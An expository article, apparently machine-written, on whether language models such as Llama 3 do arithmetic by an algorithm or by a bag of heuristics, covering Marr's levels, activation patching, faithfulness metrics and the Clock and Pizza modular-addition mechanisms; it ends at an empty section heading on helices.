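# Do trained language models have an algorithmic level? The evidence that they combine many heuristics

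## Marr's three levels and how a language model computes an answer

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. In the process, it learns some arithmetic. Given "226 - 68 =", a model such as Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, continues with 158. A child who reaches 158 on paper uses a method that a teacher could write on the board. Eight is larger than six, so the child borrows a ten and subtracts eight from sixteen, leaving 8. That leaves one ten in the next column. Six is larger than one, so the child borrows again and subtracts six from eleven, leaving 5. The hundreds column is left with 1. The same steps work for longer numbers.

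No engineer wrote steps of this kind into Llama 3. Training adjusted billions of numerical weights to improve the model's predictions, and researchers have to find out afterwards what method, if any, the weights embody. Some studies of arithmetic in language models report one compact procedure, while *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a large number of simple rules whose effects add up. The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what "method" and "algorithm" mean. Marr's three levels, which come from the study of vision, are widely used to separate those meanings.

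### Marr's cash register

In the 1970s David Marr, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grew dissatisfied with explanations of sight that stopped at single nerve cells. Physiologists had found cells that respond to hands, but Marr (1982) pointed out in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, that finding such a cell did not show how to program a hand detector. He proposed that fully understanding any machine that processes information requires three descriptions of it, and he explained them with a supermarket cash register.

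The computational level covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr argues that these conditions determine that the operation is addition. They apply regardless of how the shop writes its numbers or which machine it uses.

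Marr's algorithmic level describes how a machine carries out a computation. It specifies a representation for the input and output, meaning a formal system that makes certain information explicit, and a process that turns the input into the output. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make powers of ten easy to recognize and powers of two hard, and binary does the reverse. The choice of representation also limits the choice of process. A cash register typically uses decimal digits, adds the rightmost ones first and carries when a sum exceeds 9, which works only with numbers in columns. The same representation may still allow several processes, some faster and others more tolerant of inaccurate data.

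Finally, the implementation level describes the physical parts. A child adding from right to left may use the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors, though the materials are very different. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that played tic-tac-toe using a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose.

An earlier working paper, Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels rather than three, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. For language models, the number of levels matters less than how loosely they constrain each other. We can know that a device adds, or even have its complete wiring diagram, without knowing which algorithm it uses. Marr suggested that failures can help identify the algorithm, because different algorithms tend to fail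 in different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely because of evidence from human perception, but kept the computational theory behind it.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models. At the computational level, it starts from the training objective, which is to predict the next token. This complicates the claim that a model subtracts, because after "226 - 68 =" the model is predicting likely text. The likeliest text is usually the difference, but it can differ from the correct answer. In an experiment the paper recounts, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was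 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary writing.

### A table, a procedure or partial rules

There are at least three different ways to do arithmetic correctly. The crudest is to look up the answer in a stored table. For subtraction with whole numbers up to 1,000 and no negative answers, a complete table needs about half a million entries. A table gives the right answer for every pair of numbers it contains, but no answer for any other pair.

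A general procedure, like the child's borrowing, needs only the differences between small numbers and a rule for moving along the columns. It works on subtraction problems that nobody has seen before. Its errors tend to be systematic. For example, a child who forgets to borrow will miss every problem that requires borrowing and get the others right.

A heuristic is a partial rule that responds to some pattern in the input and favours certain answers, but cannot solve the sum alone. Three invented rules for "226 - 68 =" show how heuristics can combine. One favours every answer between 140 and 170, because the first number is a little over 220 and the second a little under 70. Another favours every answer ending in 8, because the numbers end in 6 and 8. A third favours every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which the remainders of 226 and 68 imply. If each rule gives one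 point to every answer it favours, the correct answer, 158, gets three points and every other number gets at most two, although none of the rules subtracts and they can be applied in any order. Nikankin and colleagues call an unordered collection of such rules, with their contributions added together, a bag of heuristics, and they place it somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation.

Behaviour alone will not distinguish the three on sums they can all handle, but they should differ in which other sums they get right. A bag of heuristics, unlike a table, can answer sums absent from its training. It may still fail on particular sums, for no reason visible in the problem, because the rules that apply to them happen to be weak. In a related complaint, Marr said that artificial intelligence researchers of his day too often mistook a heuristic program for a theory of its task, and frequently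 had to run the program to find out whether it would handle a given case.

### From tokens to an answer

Llama 3 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. In the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so "226 - 68 =" becomes four tokens: "226", "-", "68" and "=". This matters at the algorithmic level because the child's procedure needs columns of digits, which the model doesn't receive. Anything the model represents about the size or digits of 226 comes from training. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

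Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, at its own position in the text. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

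Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head takes something from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at a later one. In the running example the answer has to come out at the equals sign, where the vector initially carries no trace of 226 or 68, so attention has to bring them there. The other component is the feed-forward layer, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. If *a*₁ is the activation of the first neuron and **v**₁ its fixed vector, and so on up to neuron *k*, the layer adds

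*a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + … + *a*ₖ**v**ₖ

to the stream. A neuron that activates when the first number is even would add its vector for 226 and add little or nothing for 227.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the equals sign with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison produces a score called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. If 158 has the highest logit, it is the model's most probable next token.

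The final comparison is linear, apart from a rescaling step just before it. Researchers can therefore hold the scale fixed and calculate how much a given layer or neuron added to the logit of 158. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this technique direct logit attribution. A related technique, the logit lens, applies the final comparison to a vector from the middle of the network to see which tokens would score highest at that point.

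Every transformer adds up the contributions of its parts, even one that carries out a tidy procedure, so the addition alone doesn't show that a model "adds up many rules". Evidence for a bag of heuristics would have to come from what each contribution responds to and whether anything coordinates the contributions.

Another difficulty with studying neurons one at a time is that a model can store more features than it has neurons. In this field, a feature is a direction (or a set of directions) in the space of activations that represents some property of the input, such as "the first number is even". Features can share neurons, which is called superposition. This works tolerably well when few features are active at once, because they then interfere little with each other. The residual stream also has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer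 typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the stream has received output from about a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions. As a result, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a property that matters to the model's computation may have no neuron of its own. An inventory of neurons will then miss that property or find it in fragments.

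All of this describes a single pass through the network, and the conflicting studies concern answers that a model produces in one pass, without written working. Writing out intermediate steps before answering changes what models can do. Ku and colleagues report that models chose between gambles almost entirely rationally when they reasoned in writing, and noisily when they did not. A model that writes out its borrowing follows the child's procedure on the page, where anyone can check it. But each token of that working still comes from its own pass, and the model has to subtract 8 from 16 in one of those passes.

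### Finding the parts that matter

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Researchers look for circuits by interfering with the model while it runs.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Nikankin and colleagues did the same with arithmetic. They paired "226 - 68 =" with another random prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", overwrote one attention head or MLP layer at a time,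 and measured how far probability moved from 158 to 38.

Patching detects only the parts of a model that handle the difference between the two prompts. If the second prompt had been the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the experiment would have located the parts that track language. The direction of the swap also matters. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the original run shows which parts are necessary for the answer, while putting activations from the original prompt into the altered run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, disabling one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who tests only for necessity will overlook both. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when the main one fails, which in one study compensated for about 70% of what was lost. If a model relies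 on many overlapping rules, removing them one at a time will understate their combined contribution.

Ablation removes a part's contribution. Setting the activation to zero is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network and may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Many researchers instead substitute the part's average activation over a set of prompts, which removes the information that varies between prompts but keeps what they share, such as the fact that each one is a sum.

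With a candidate circuit in hand, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much performance survives. They call the surviving share the circuit's faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take the logit of the correct answer and divide it by the highest logit of any token, which gives a value NL. For a circuit *c* in a model *M*, with ∅ standing for the model with every component averaged out, faithfulness is

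F(*c*) = (NL(*c*) − NL(∅)) / (NL(*M*) − NL(∅)).

As an example with invented numbers, if NL is 1 for the intact model, 0.4 for the fully averaged model and 0.94 for the circuit, then faithfulness is (0.94 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.9. NL falls below 1 only when a wrong token outscores the correct one, so a circuit can have high faithfulness and still answer many prompts wrongly. A faithfulness of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit gets 90% of the sums right.

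The faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher removes parts of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed over whether to remove whole components or single connections between them, what to put in their place, and at which token positions. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices on published circuits, the scores often changed substantially. They conclude that a score reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the circuit. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar problem with patching, based on tests on models of up to six billion parameters. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the procedure used, and scores from different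 studies are not directly comparable.

A circuit that passes every such test is still a list of parts. Ku and colleagues class activation patching among the tools for the implementation level, whereas the question about "226 - 68 =" concerns the algorithmic level. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with grammar. The claim that certain neurons encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural is about implementation. An algorithmic claim would be that the model finds the subject, determines its number and then picks the matching verb form, which requires evidence about what the parts represent and how each step uses the result of the one before.

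## Arithmetic in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J as a sum of many simple rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure or by remembering examples from their training text. They studied the eight- and seventy-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3; GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021; and Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They gave none of the models extra training in arithmetic. Most of the detailed results come from the smaller Llama 3, as do the numbers below unless another model is named.

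Each test problem applies one of the four basic operations to two whole numbers between 0 and 300, with division rounded down to a whole number. The answer must be a single token, which excludes negative results and, for Llama 3, results above 1,000. The smaller Llama 3 gets 97% of the additions right, 96% of the subtractions, 84% of the multiplications and 92% of the divisions.

The researchers used only arithmetic problems that a model answers correctly, 100 for each operation to locate the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. This filters out parts of the model that have nothing to do with correct arithmetic. It also means the result explains only correct answers, which are rare for the weaker models. Pythia-6.9B gets 4% of the subtractions right and GPT-J 9%. Their division scores are higher, at 75% and 64%, mainly because half of the permitted divisions have the answer 0.

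### Locating the circuit

When the researchers patched a component of the "226 - 68 =" run with its activation from "21 + 17 =", they scored the effect as

*E* = ½ [ (*P*\*(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P*\*(158)) / *P*\*(158) ],

where *P* is a token's probability before the patch and *P*\* its probability afterwards. Both terms are relative changes. If a patch raised 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and cut 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 (invented numbers), the terms would be 4 and 2, and the effect would be 3.

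Few of the model's 1,024 attention heads had a large effect. Six are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20. Three heads serve all four operations. One copies information to the equals sign from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. The researchers also blocked any earlier attention that could have carried information from elsewhere into those three positions, and the circuit worked as well as before. The equals sign therefore receives information only about 68 from the position of 68, and it is the first place where the model can combine the two numbers.

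By then the model has added some facts about each number. Neurons in the first MLP layer respond to properties of single numbers. One is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers ending in 8. The third would be active for 68 but not for 226.

The whole circuit keeps every MLP layer and drops only attention heads, so its faithfulness of 0.96 shows that a handful of heads can deliver the numbers and the operator. It doesn't show how the MLP layers turn them into an answer.

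Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes to find where the answer appears. Each probe is a simple classifier that takes the vector at one layer and position and tries to predict which of 1,000 possible answers is correct. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. Nearly all of the circuit's remaining components at that depth are MLP layers, so the researchers concluded that the later MLP layers write the answer into the residual stream.

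However, the answer emerges gradually across layers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained similar probes on the same model. Their probe for ordinary sums first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at layer 29, with 92%. We would expect a gradual rise if many small contributions build up the answer, but a procedure with several steps could also produce one.

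### From layers to neurons

In compact form, the sum that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream is

**h** = Σₙ *a*ₙ**v**ₙ.

If **u**₁₅₈ is the stored vector that the model uses to score 158, direct logit attribution splits the layer's contribution to that logit in the same way:

Σₙ *a*ₙ(**v**ₙ · **u**₁₅₈).

Each term has two factors. The activation *a*ₙ depends on the prompt. The product **v**ₙ · **u**₁₅₈ is the same for every prompt and measures how much the neuron promotes 158 per unit of activation. A neuron strongly promotes 158 only if it is active for "226 - 68 =" and this product is large.

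Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time and found that few of them mattered much. For each operation, they then kept the 200 most important neurons in each of the sixteen later layers, about 1.5% of each layer, and set the rest to their average activations. Faithfulness remained high with these 3,200 neurons. On average, the sets for any two operations share about 2,240 neurons, or 54% of the neurons that appear in either set.

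The researchers mapped each important neuron's activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers, and applied the logit lens to its output vector to see which numbers it promoted. This approach treats a neuron as a pattern paired with the outputs it promotes. Mor Geva and colleagues had developed this view in 2021, using topics and short phrases as the patterns.

Many maps show patterns that a person can recognise at a glance. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, which includes the running example's answer of 158. Another neuron responds when the result ends in 8. A third depends only on the second number, and is active when dividing that number by 50 leaves a remainder between 5 and 25. It is also active in the running example, where the second number is 68 and the remainder is 18.

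The neurons for the result range and the last digit are what the researchers call direct heuristics. Their activation depends on both numbers, and their output vectors favour the matching answers. The neuron that depends on 68 alone is an indirect heuristic. It can't favour the right answer by itself because 68 is compatible with any result. Its output vector often carries information for later layers instead.

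The following table shows how direct heuristics can single out 158. Each rule adds its weight to every answer it favours. All the weights, the second range and the rule for even results are invented.

| Rule | Weight | 158 | 168 | 148 | 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Result ends in 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Result between 130 and 160 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
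| Result is even | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two ranges are wide, but they overlap only from 150 to 160, where 158 is the only number ending in 8. Any number ending in 8 is even, so 158 still scores highest if the rule for even results is removed. Removing the rule for the last digit instead leaves 158 tied with the five other even numbers from 150 to 160. In the real model, activations vary in strength and hundreds of neurons contribute.

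These patterns are also the main evidence against the idea that the models look up answers in a stored table. When both numbers are between 0 and 300, 4,216 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, and a neuron that responds to all of them does not store any particular one.

### Sorting the neurons into types

The examples above could be a few unusually clear cases among thousands. To find out how common such cases are, the researchers defined five types of rule and wrote an algorithm to match neurons to them.

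- Range rules apply when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval. The intervals were mostly 10, 30, 50 or 100 wide. One addition neuron matched results from 240 to 270, and the numbers it favours most are 254, 255, 253 and 256.
- Modulo rules apply when a number or the result leaves a certain remainder on division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15. One multiplication neuron matched multiples of 13. The ten numbers it favours most, including 585, 936 and 364, are all multiples of 13.
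- Pattern rules concern digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place together with a 2 in the units place. A rule about the last digit alone belongs here.
- Identical-operand rules apply when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, neurons of this type favour 0.
- Multi-result rules occur only in division and favour a set of two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

To test whether a neuron implements a rule, such as one about results between 150 and 180, the algorithm first lists the subtractions that fit the rule, in this case 4,216. It then ranks all subtractions by the neuron's activation. For a direct heuristic, it ranks them by the activation multiplied by the logit that the neuron's vector gives to the correct answer, so that the ranking reflects how much the neuron helps produce that answer. Finally, it counts how many of the 4,216 highest-ranked subtractions fit the rule.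 If at least 60% do, here about 2,530, the neuron counts as implementing the rule. One neuron can match several rules.

By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule type. A match is stronger evidence for a narrow rule than for a broad one. About 9% of all the subtractions have results between 150 and 180, so a neuron with no pattern would score around 0.09 for that rule, far below the threshold. About half have even results, so a neuron with no pattern would score around 0.5 for that rule, and a weak tendency would be enough to reach the threshold. The researchers had no independent record of which neurons implement which rules, and they set the threshold by estimating false matches by hand.

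The labels are approximate in other ways. A neuron active when the second number lies between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200", because the labelling algorithm tests only certain intervals. One subtraction neuron has the label "result divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it favours most, from 96 to 768, are all divisible by 16.

A deeper limit is that people chose the types of rule by looking at activation maps and naming the patterns they recognised, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a human bias. The neurons that matched no rule still affect the answers, but their maps show no pattern that a person can easily name. These neurons may follow rules that nobody thought to define, or they may affect the answers in some other way.

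The pattern rules are also relevant to the researchers' caution about models that read numbers digit by digit. Llama 3 receives 226 as one unit, but it has neurons that respond to a single digit, which suggests that it has recovered the digits anyway. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports evidence of such an encoding. If the digits are available inside the model, multi-digit tokens can't be the whole reason the researchers found no column-by-column procedure. But a model that reads and writes single digits produces its answer over several passes, and could handle one column in each.

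### Removing the rules

A neuron can show a clear pattern without having much effect on the answer, so the researchers ran two ablation experiments, one organised by rule and the other by sum.

In the experiment organised by rule, they set every neuron that matched a given rule to zero, then measured accuracy on 100 problems to which the rule applies and 100 to which it doesn't. For the rule "the first number is even", the first group could include "226 - 68 =". Accuracy generally fell further on the problems to which the rule applied, as the account predicts, but the average fall on those problems was only 29 percentage points, from 95%.

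Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons don't respond to every sum that fits their rule, so removing them doesn't affect the sums they miss. Each sum also draws on several types of rule, so the others still push up the correct answer, as they do in the invented table when the rule for even results is removed. Both explanations are plausible, but a modest fall is also compatible with a further mechanism that the rules leave out. Setting neurons to zero, rather than to their averages, adds a little uncertainty, though the comparison with sums outside the rule controls for some of it.

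The experiment organised by sum is a stronger test. For each correctly answered sum, the researchers worked out which rules apply to it and removed the neurons that best match those rules, up to a set number. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from those associated with rules that don't apply. Removing the relevant neurons did far more damage in both versions of Llama 3. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J showed the same effect, but more weakly than the larger Llama 3.

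This result is important because the researchers could use the labels to predict, from the numbers and the answer alone, which neurons a particular sum depends on. Removing a few randomly chosen neurons from the same pool of important ones would not have told them that.

Showing that the answer depends on certain neurons doesn't settle whether a more orderly process happens upstream of them. Suppose a model computed 226 − 68 by some compact procedure, then conveyed the result to the output through neurons for result ranges and last digits. Removing those neurons would destroy the answer in that model too. To rule this out, a study would also have to explain what makes the neurons active for the right sums.

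### Wrong answers

If the model combines partial rules, its mistakes should come from missing or weak rules. Nikankin and colleagues tested both possibilities on 50 sums the model got right and 50 it got wrong.

They first tested whether the model fails because it has too few heuristics, by counting the heuristic neurons associated with each sum. The sums it got wrong had more of these neurons on average. They then added up how much the neurons contributed to the logit of the correct answer, and the total was slightly higher for the sums the model got right. They conclude that the model usually fails because its heuristics raise the correct answer's logit too little, either because a neuron doesn't respond when it should or because its output vector gives that answer a low score.

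The evidence for this is weak. The samples are small, the difference is slight, and some difference was to be expected, because a wrong answer means by definition that another token had a higher logit than the correct one. The analysis also covers only support for the correct answer, although a strong push towards a wrong answer would cause the same failure.

The comparison also doesn't account for what the wrong answers were. Applying Marr's suggestion that different algorithms fail in different ways would require examining them. Errors that occur mainly when borrowing is necessary would point to a column procedure with a faulty step. Answers with the right last digit but the wrong tens would suggest that rules for the digits and rules for the size of the result had supported different answers.

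The study is also limited to numbers up to 300. These are common in ordinary text, and a bag of heuristics can handle them very well. The larger Llama 3 gets 99% of the subtractions and multiplications right. A general procedure would do better than heuristics on much longer numbers, but the study excludes these by requiring single-token answers. The study therefore identifies parts of a mechanism that works on small numbers, but doesn't test how well that mechanism works on larger ones.

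### How the rules develop during training

The researchers used Pythia-6.9B to check whether a model starts with one arithmetic method and later replaces it with another. They examined copies of it at intervals of 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with what they considered good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

The rules built up gradually. The share of neurons that already matched their final rule types rose over the course of training. Other heuristic neurons existed along the way and later lost their importance, but on average the neurons that lasted accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution at each stage.

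Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the sum-by-sum ablation at every stage of training, using 50 correctly answered sums for each operation. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. On their summary page, they take this as evidence that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely at any point in training.

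That conclusion is strongest against a rival mechanism that uses different neurons. If such a mechanism had produced the answers, accuracy should have survived the removal of the heuristic neurons. The test would not have detected a procedure that passes its result through the same neurons. The experiment also begins at training step 23,000 and uses a model that gets most additions, subtractions and multiplications wrong even at the end of training.

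Deng, Li and colleagues report in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that models learning multiplication first pick up shortcuts that need only a few of the input tokens, and later learn more complex patterns over several tokens. This again suggests that models accumulate shortcuts and never acquire the usual algorithm.

Nikankin and colleagues suggest from their findings that if models commit to simple rules early in training and then reinforce them, improving their arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture, and adjusting a finished model's activations may not be enough. They leave open whether regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, would help.

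### The same neurons in word problems and code

All the sums so far had the form "226 - 68 =". A model could have one collection of rules for sums written in symbols and other collections for sums in other kinds of text. Naganna and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on three Llama 3 models with about one, three and eight billion parameters. They presented the same sums as symbols, as short word problems and as Python code, always with the answer as the next token.

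Accuracy depends heavily on how a problem is written. On the same 2,520 multiplications, the eight-billion-parameter model got 75% right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems. The smallest model got 21% right in symbols and 73% in code. These differences could arise because each format has its own circuit, some better than others, or because the formats share a circuit that doesn't always receive the right input.

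The researchers ranked the later-layer neurons by importance for each format separately, again using sums that the model answered correctly, and then checked which ones ranked near the top for all three. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and declined as the researchers included less important ones. The formats therefore share some of their most important neurons, while the less important ones are more specialised to particular formats.

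In ablation tests, the researchers kept only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers and replaced the others with their average activations. Faithfulness came close to the full model's for addition and subtraction, but this required drawing on roughly the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer in each format. Multiplication and division recovered more slowly. Removing just the shared neurons sharply reduced faithfulness, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. All these tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons still received properly prepared input.

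For the transfer test, the researchers picked pairs of numbers that the model handled correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. During the failed run, they replaced the activations of the shared neurons at the last token with those from the successful run. For transfers from code or word problems into symbols, replacing the activations of about the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The transfers also corrected 80% to 85% of the failures in multiplication. In division, they corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but were less consistent when the activations came from code. Replacing the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

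Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format arise mostly because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a separate circuit. The shared route to the output is well supported, but the high repair rates are less surprising given what is transplanted. If the shared neurons respond to results between 150 and 180 and to results ending in 8, their activations in a successful run already carry the answer 158, so copying them supplies the answer to the failed run. Random neurons would carry little of the answer, so they are a weak baseline. The test shows that the model can use these neurons to produce the answer in any format, but it doesn't show where the failed run went wrong.

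The shared neurons also don't always match the same families of rules in all three formats. By the classification method of Nikankin and colleagues, 54% of the shared neurons in the eight-billion-parameter model did so for addition, but only 20% to 25% did for the other operations, with an average of 30.6%. These rates are well above chance, which would give about 5% for addition and less for the rest.

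An exact match is a strict standard, because a neuron can belong to several families and losing one breaks the match. A neuron can lose a label when its score slips from 0.61 to 0.59. A more lenient measure divides the number of labels that two formats share by the total number of distinct labels that either gives the neuron. By that measure, the average agreement was 0.75. The paper describes the neurons' roles as consistent across formats. A more cautious reading is that the roles are similar, and that the claim "this neuron implements this rule" partly reflects the format in which the neuron was tested.

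This reuse makes the collection of rules look less loose in one respect. The earlier layers appear to turn quite different texts, such as word problems and code, into a form that the same late neurons can use. This is something like a subroutine, a piece of code that different parts of a program call for the same job. If the rules were tied to particular strings of text, word problems and code should have had their own.

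But reuse doesn't show that the rules inside the subroutine are ordered, since a stored table could serve three formats as well as a borrowing procedure could. The indirect heuristics are better evidence of order because they pass information to later layers. If a direct heuristic depends on that information, it has to run after the indirect one, and "unordered" is too strong a description of the whole collection. Whether a collection with this much structure counts as an algorithm depends on how "algorithm" is defined.

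It is also unclear from the labels how the rules get their input. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the most common families among the shared addition neurons concern the result's digits, remainder or range. To apply a simple rule such as "favour answers that end in 8 when the difference ends in 8", the model has to work out that the difference between 226 and 68 ends in 8. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the late neurons build on the facts that the first MLP layer adds about each number, but they don't trace the steps from those facts to a property of the difference. For addition, one proposal is that the model represents the numbers as angles and adds the angles.

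## Addition by adding angles: one procedure proposed for the same models

The idea of adding angles comes from much smaller networks trained only on modular addition, which wraps around at some number *n*, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

### Clocks and pizzas

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did modular addition with *n* = 113. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the network placed each number on a circle and added the angles. This method became known as the Clock algorithm.

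On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is worth 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is at 270° and five hours are another 150°. The total is 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, which is two o'clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so adding two angles *α* and *β* requires the identities

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β*.

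For 270°, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 150°, they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, which is the sine of 60°.

Both identities multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. The residual stream only adds vectors, so another part of the network has to multiply the coordinates. Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to attention.

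The network gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*), where the frequency *f* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to *n* go round the circle. The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct. But with *f* = 1 and *n* = 113, the two neighbouring numbers score 0.998, which is almost as high. The networks in the study used between three and eight frequencies. A number next to the answer on one circle is usually far from it on another, so adding the scores widens the gap between the correct answer and the other candidates.

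Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a rival method in similar networks, also in 2023, and called it the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, because

cos *α* + cos *β* = 2 cos((*α* − *β*)/2) cos((*α* + *β*)/2),

and the same holds for the sines. The average of nine o'clock and five o'clock points towards seven, and doubling seven gives 14, or two o'clock. A later part of the network has to do the doubling. The method has a weakness that the Clock lacks, because the average shrinks as the two numbers move apart. Points on opposite sides of the circle average to zero, and the network has to rely on its other frequencies for those sums.

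Zhong and colleagues showed that training settings could determine which of the two methods a network learned, and that one network could contain both. This seemed to be evidence against the hope that networks trained on the same task converge on the same solution.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the two methods are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the ordinary theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the number below 91 that fits both results.

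This requires *n* to have suitable factors, and a prime number has none. McCracken and colleagues show how a neuron can do something similar when *n* is prime. Suppose a neuron responds to *a* according to cos(2π × 11*a*/*n*). If *n* is 66, the response depends only on the remainder when *a* is divided by 6, so it is the same for 1, 7, 13 and so on. If *n* is 67, adding 6 to *a* moves the angle 66/67 of the way round the circle, so the neuron responds almost identically to 1 and 7. A coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder, and McCracken and colleagues call the numbers that activate this neuron an approximate coset. The proposed procedure uses several such neurons at each of several frequencies and adds up their support for the answers that fit.

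McCracken and colleagues trained Clock, Pizza and plainer feed-forward networks with one to four layers. When they replaced neurons with fitted sine waves, accuracy held across many training settings, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*, as their mathematical analysis predicts. When *n* was 66, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact remainders.

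These results support a shared description, but it leaves out how a network gets from the two input positions to the position of the sum, which is where Clock and Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues compare the description to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm or two depends on how much detail an algorithm has to specify.

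### Numbers as helices in pretrained models

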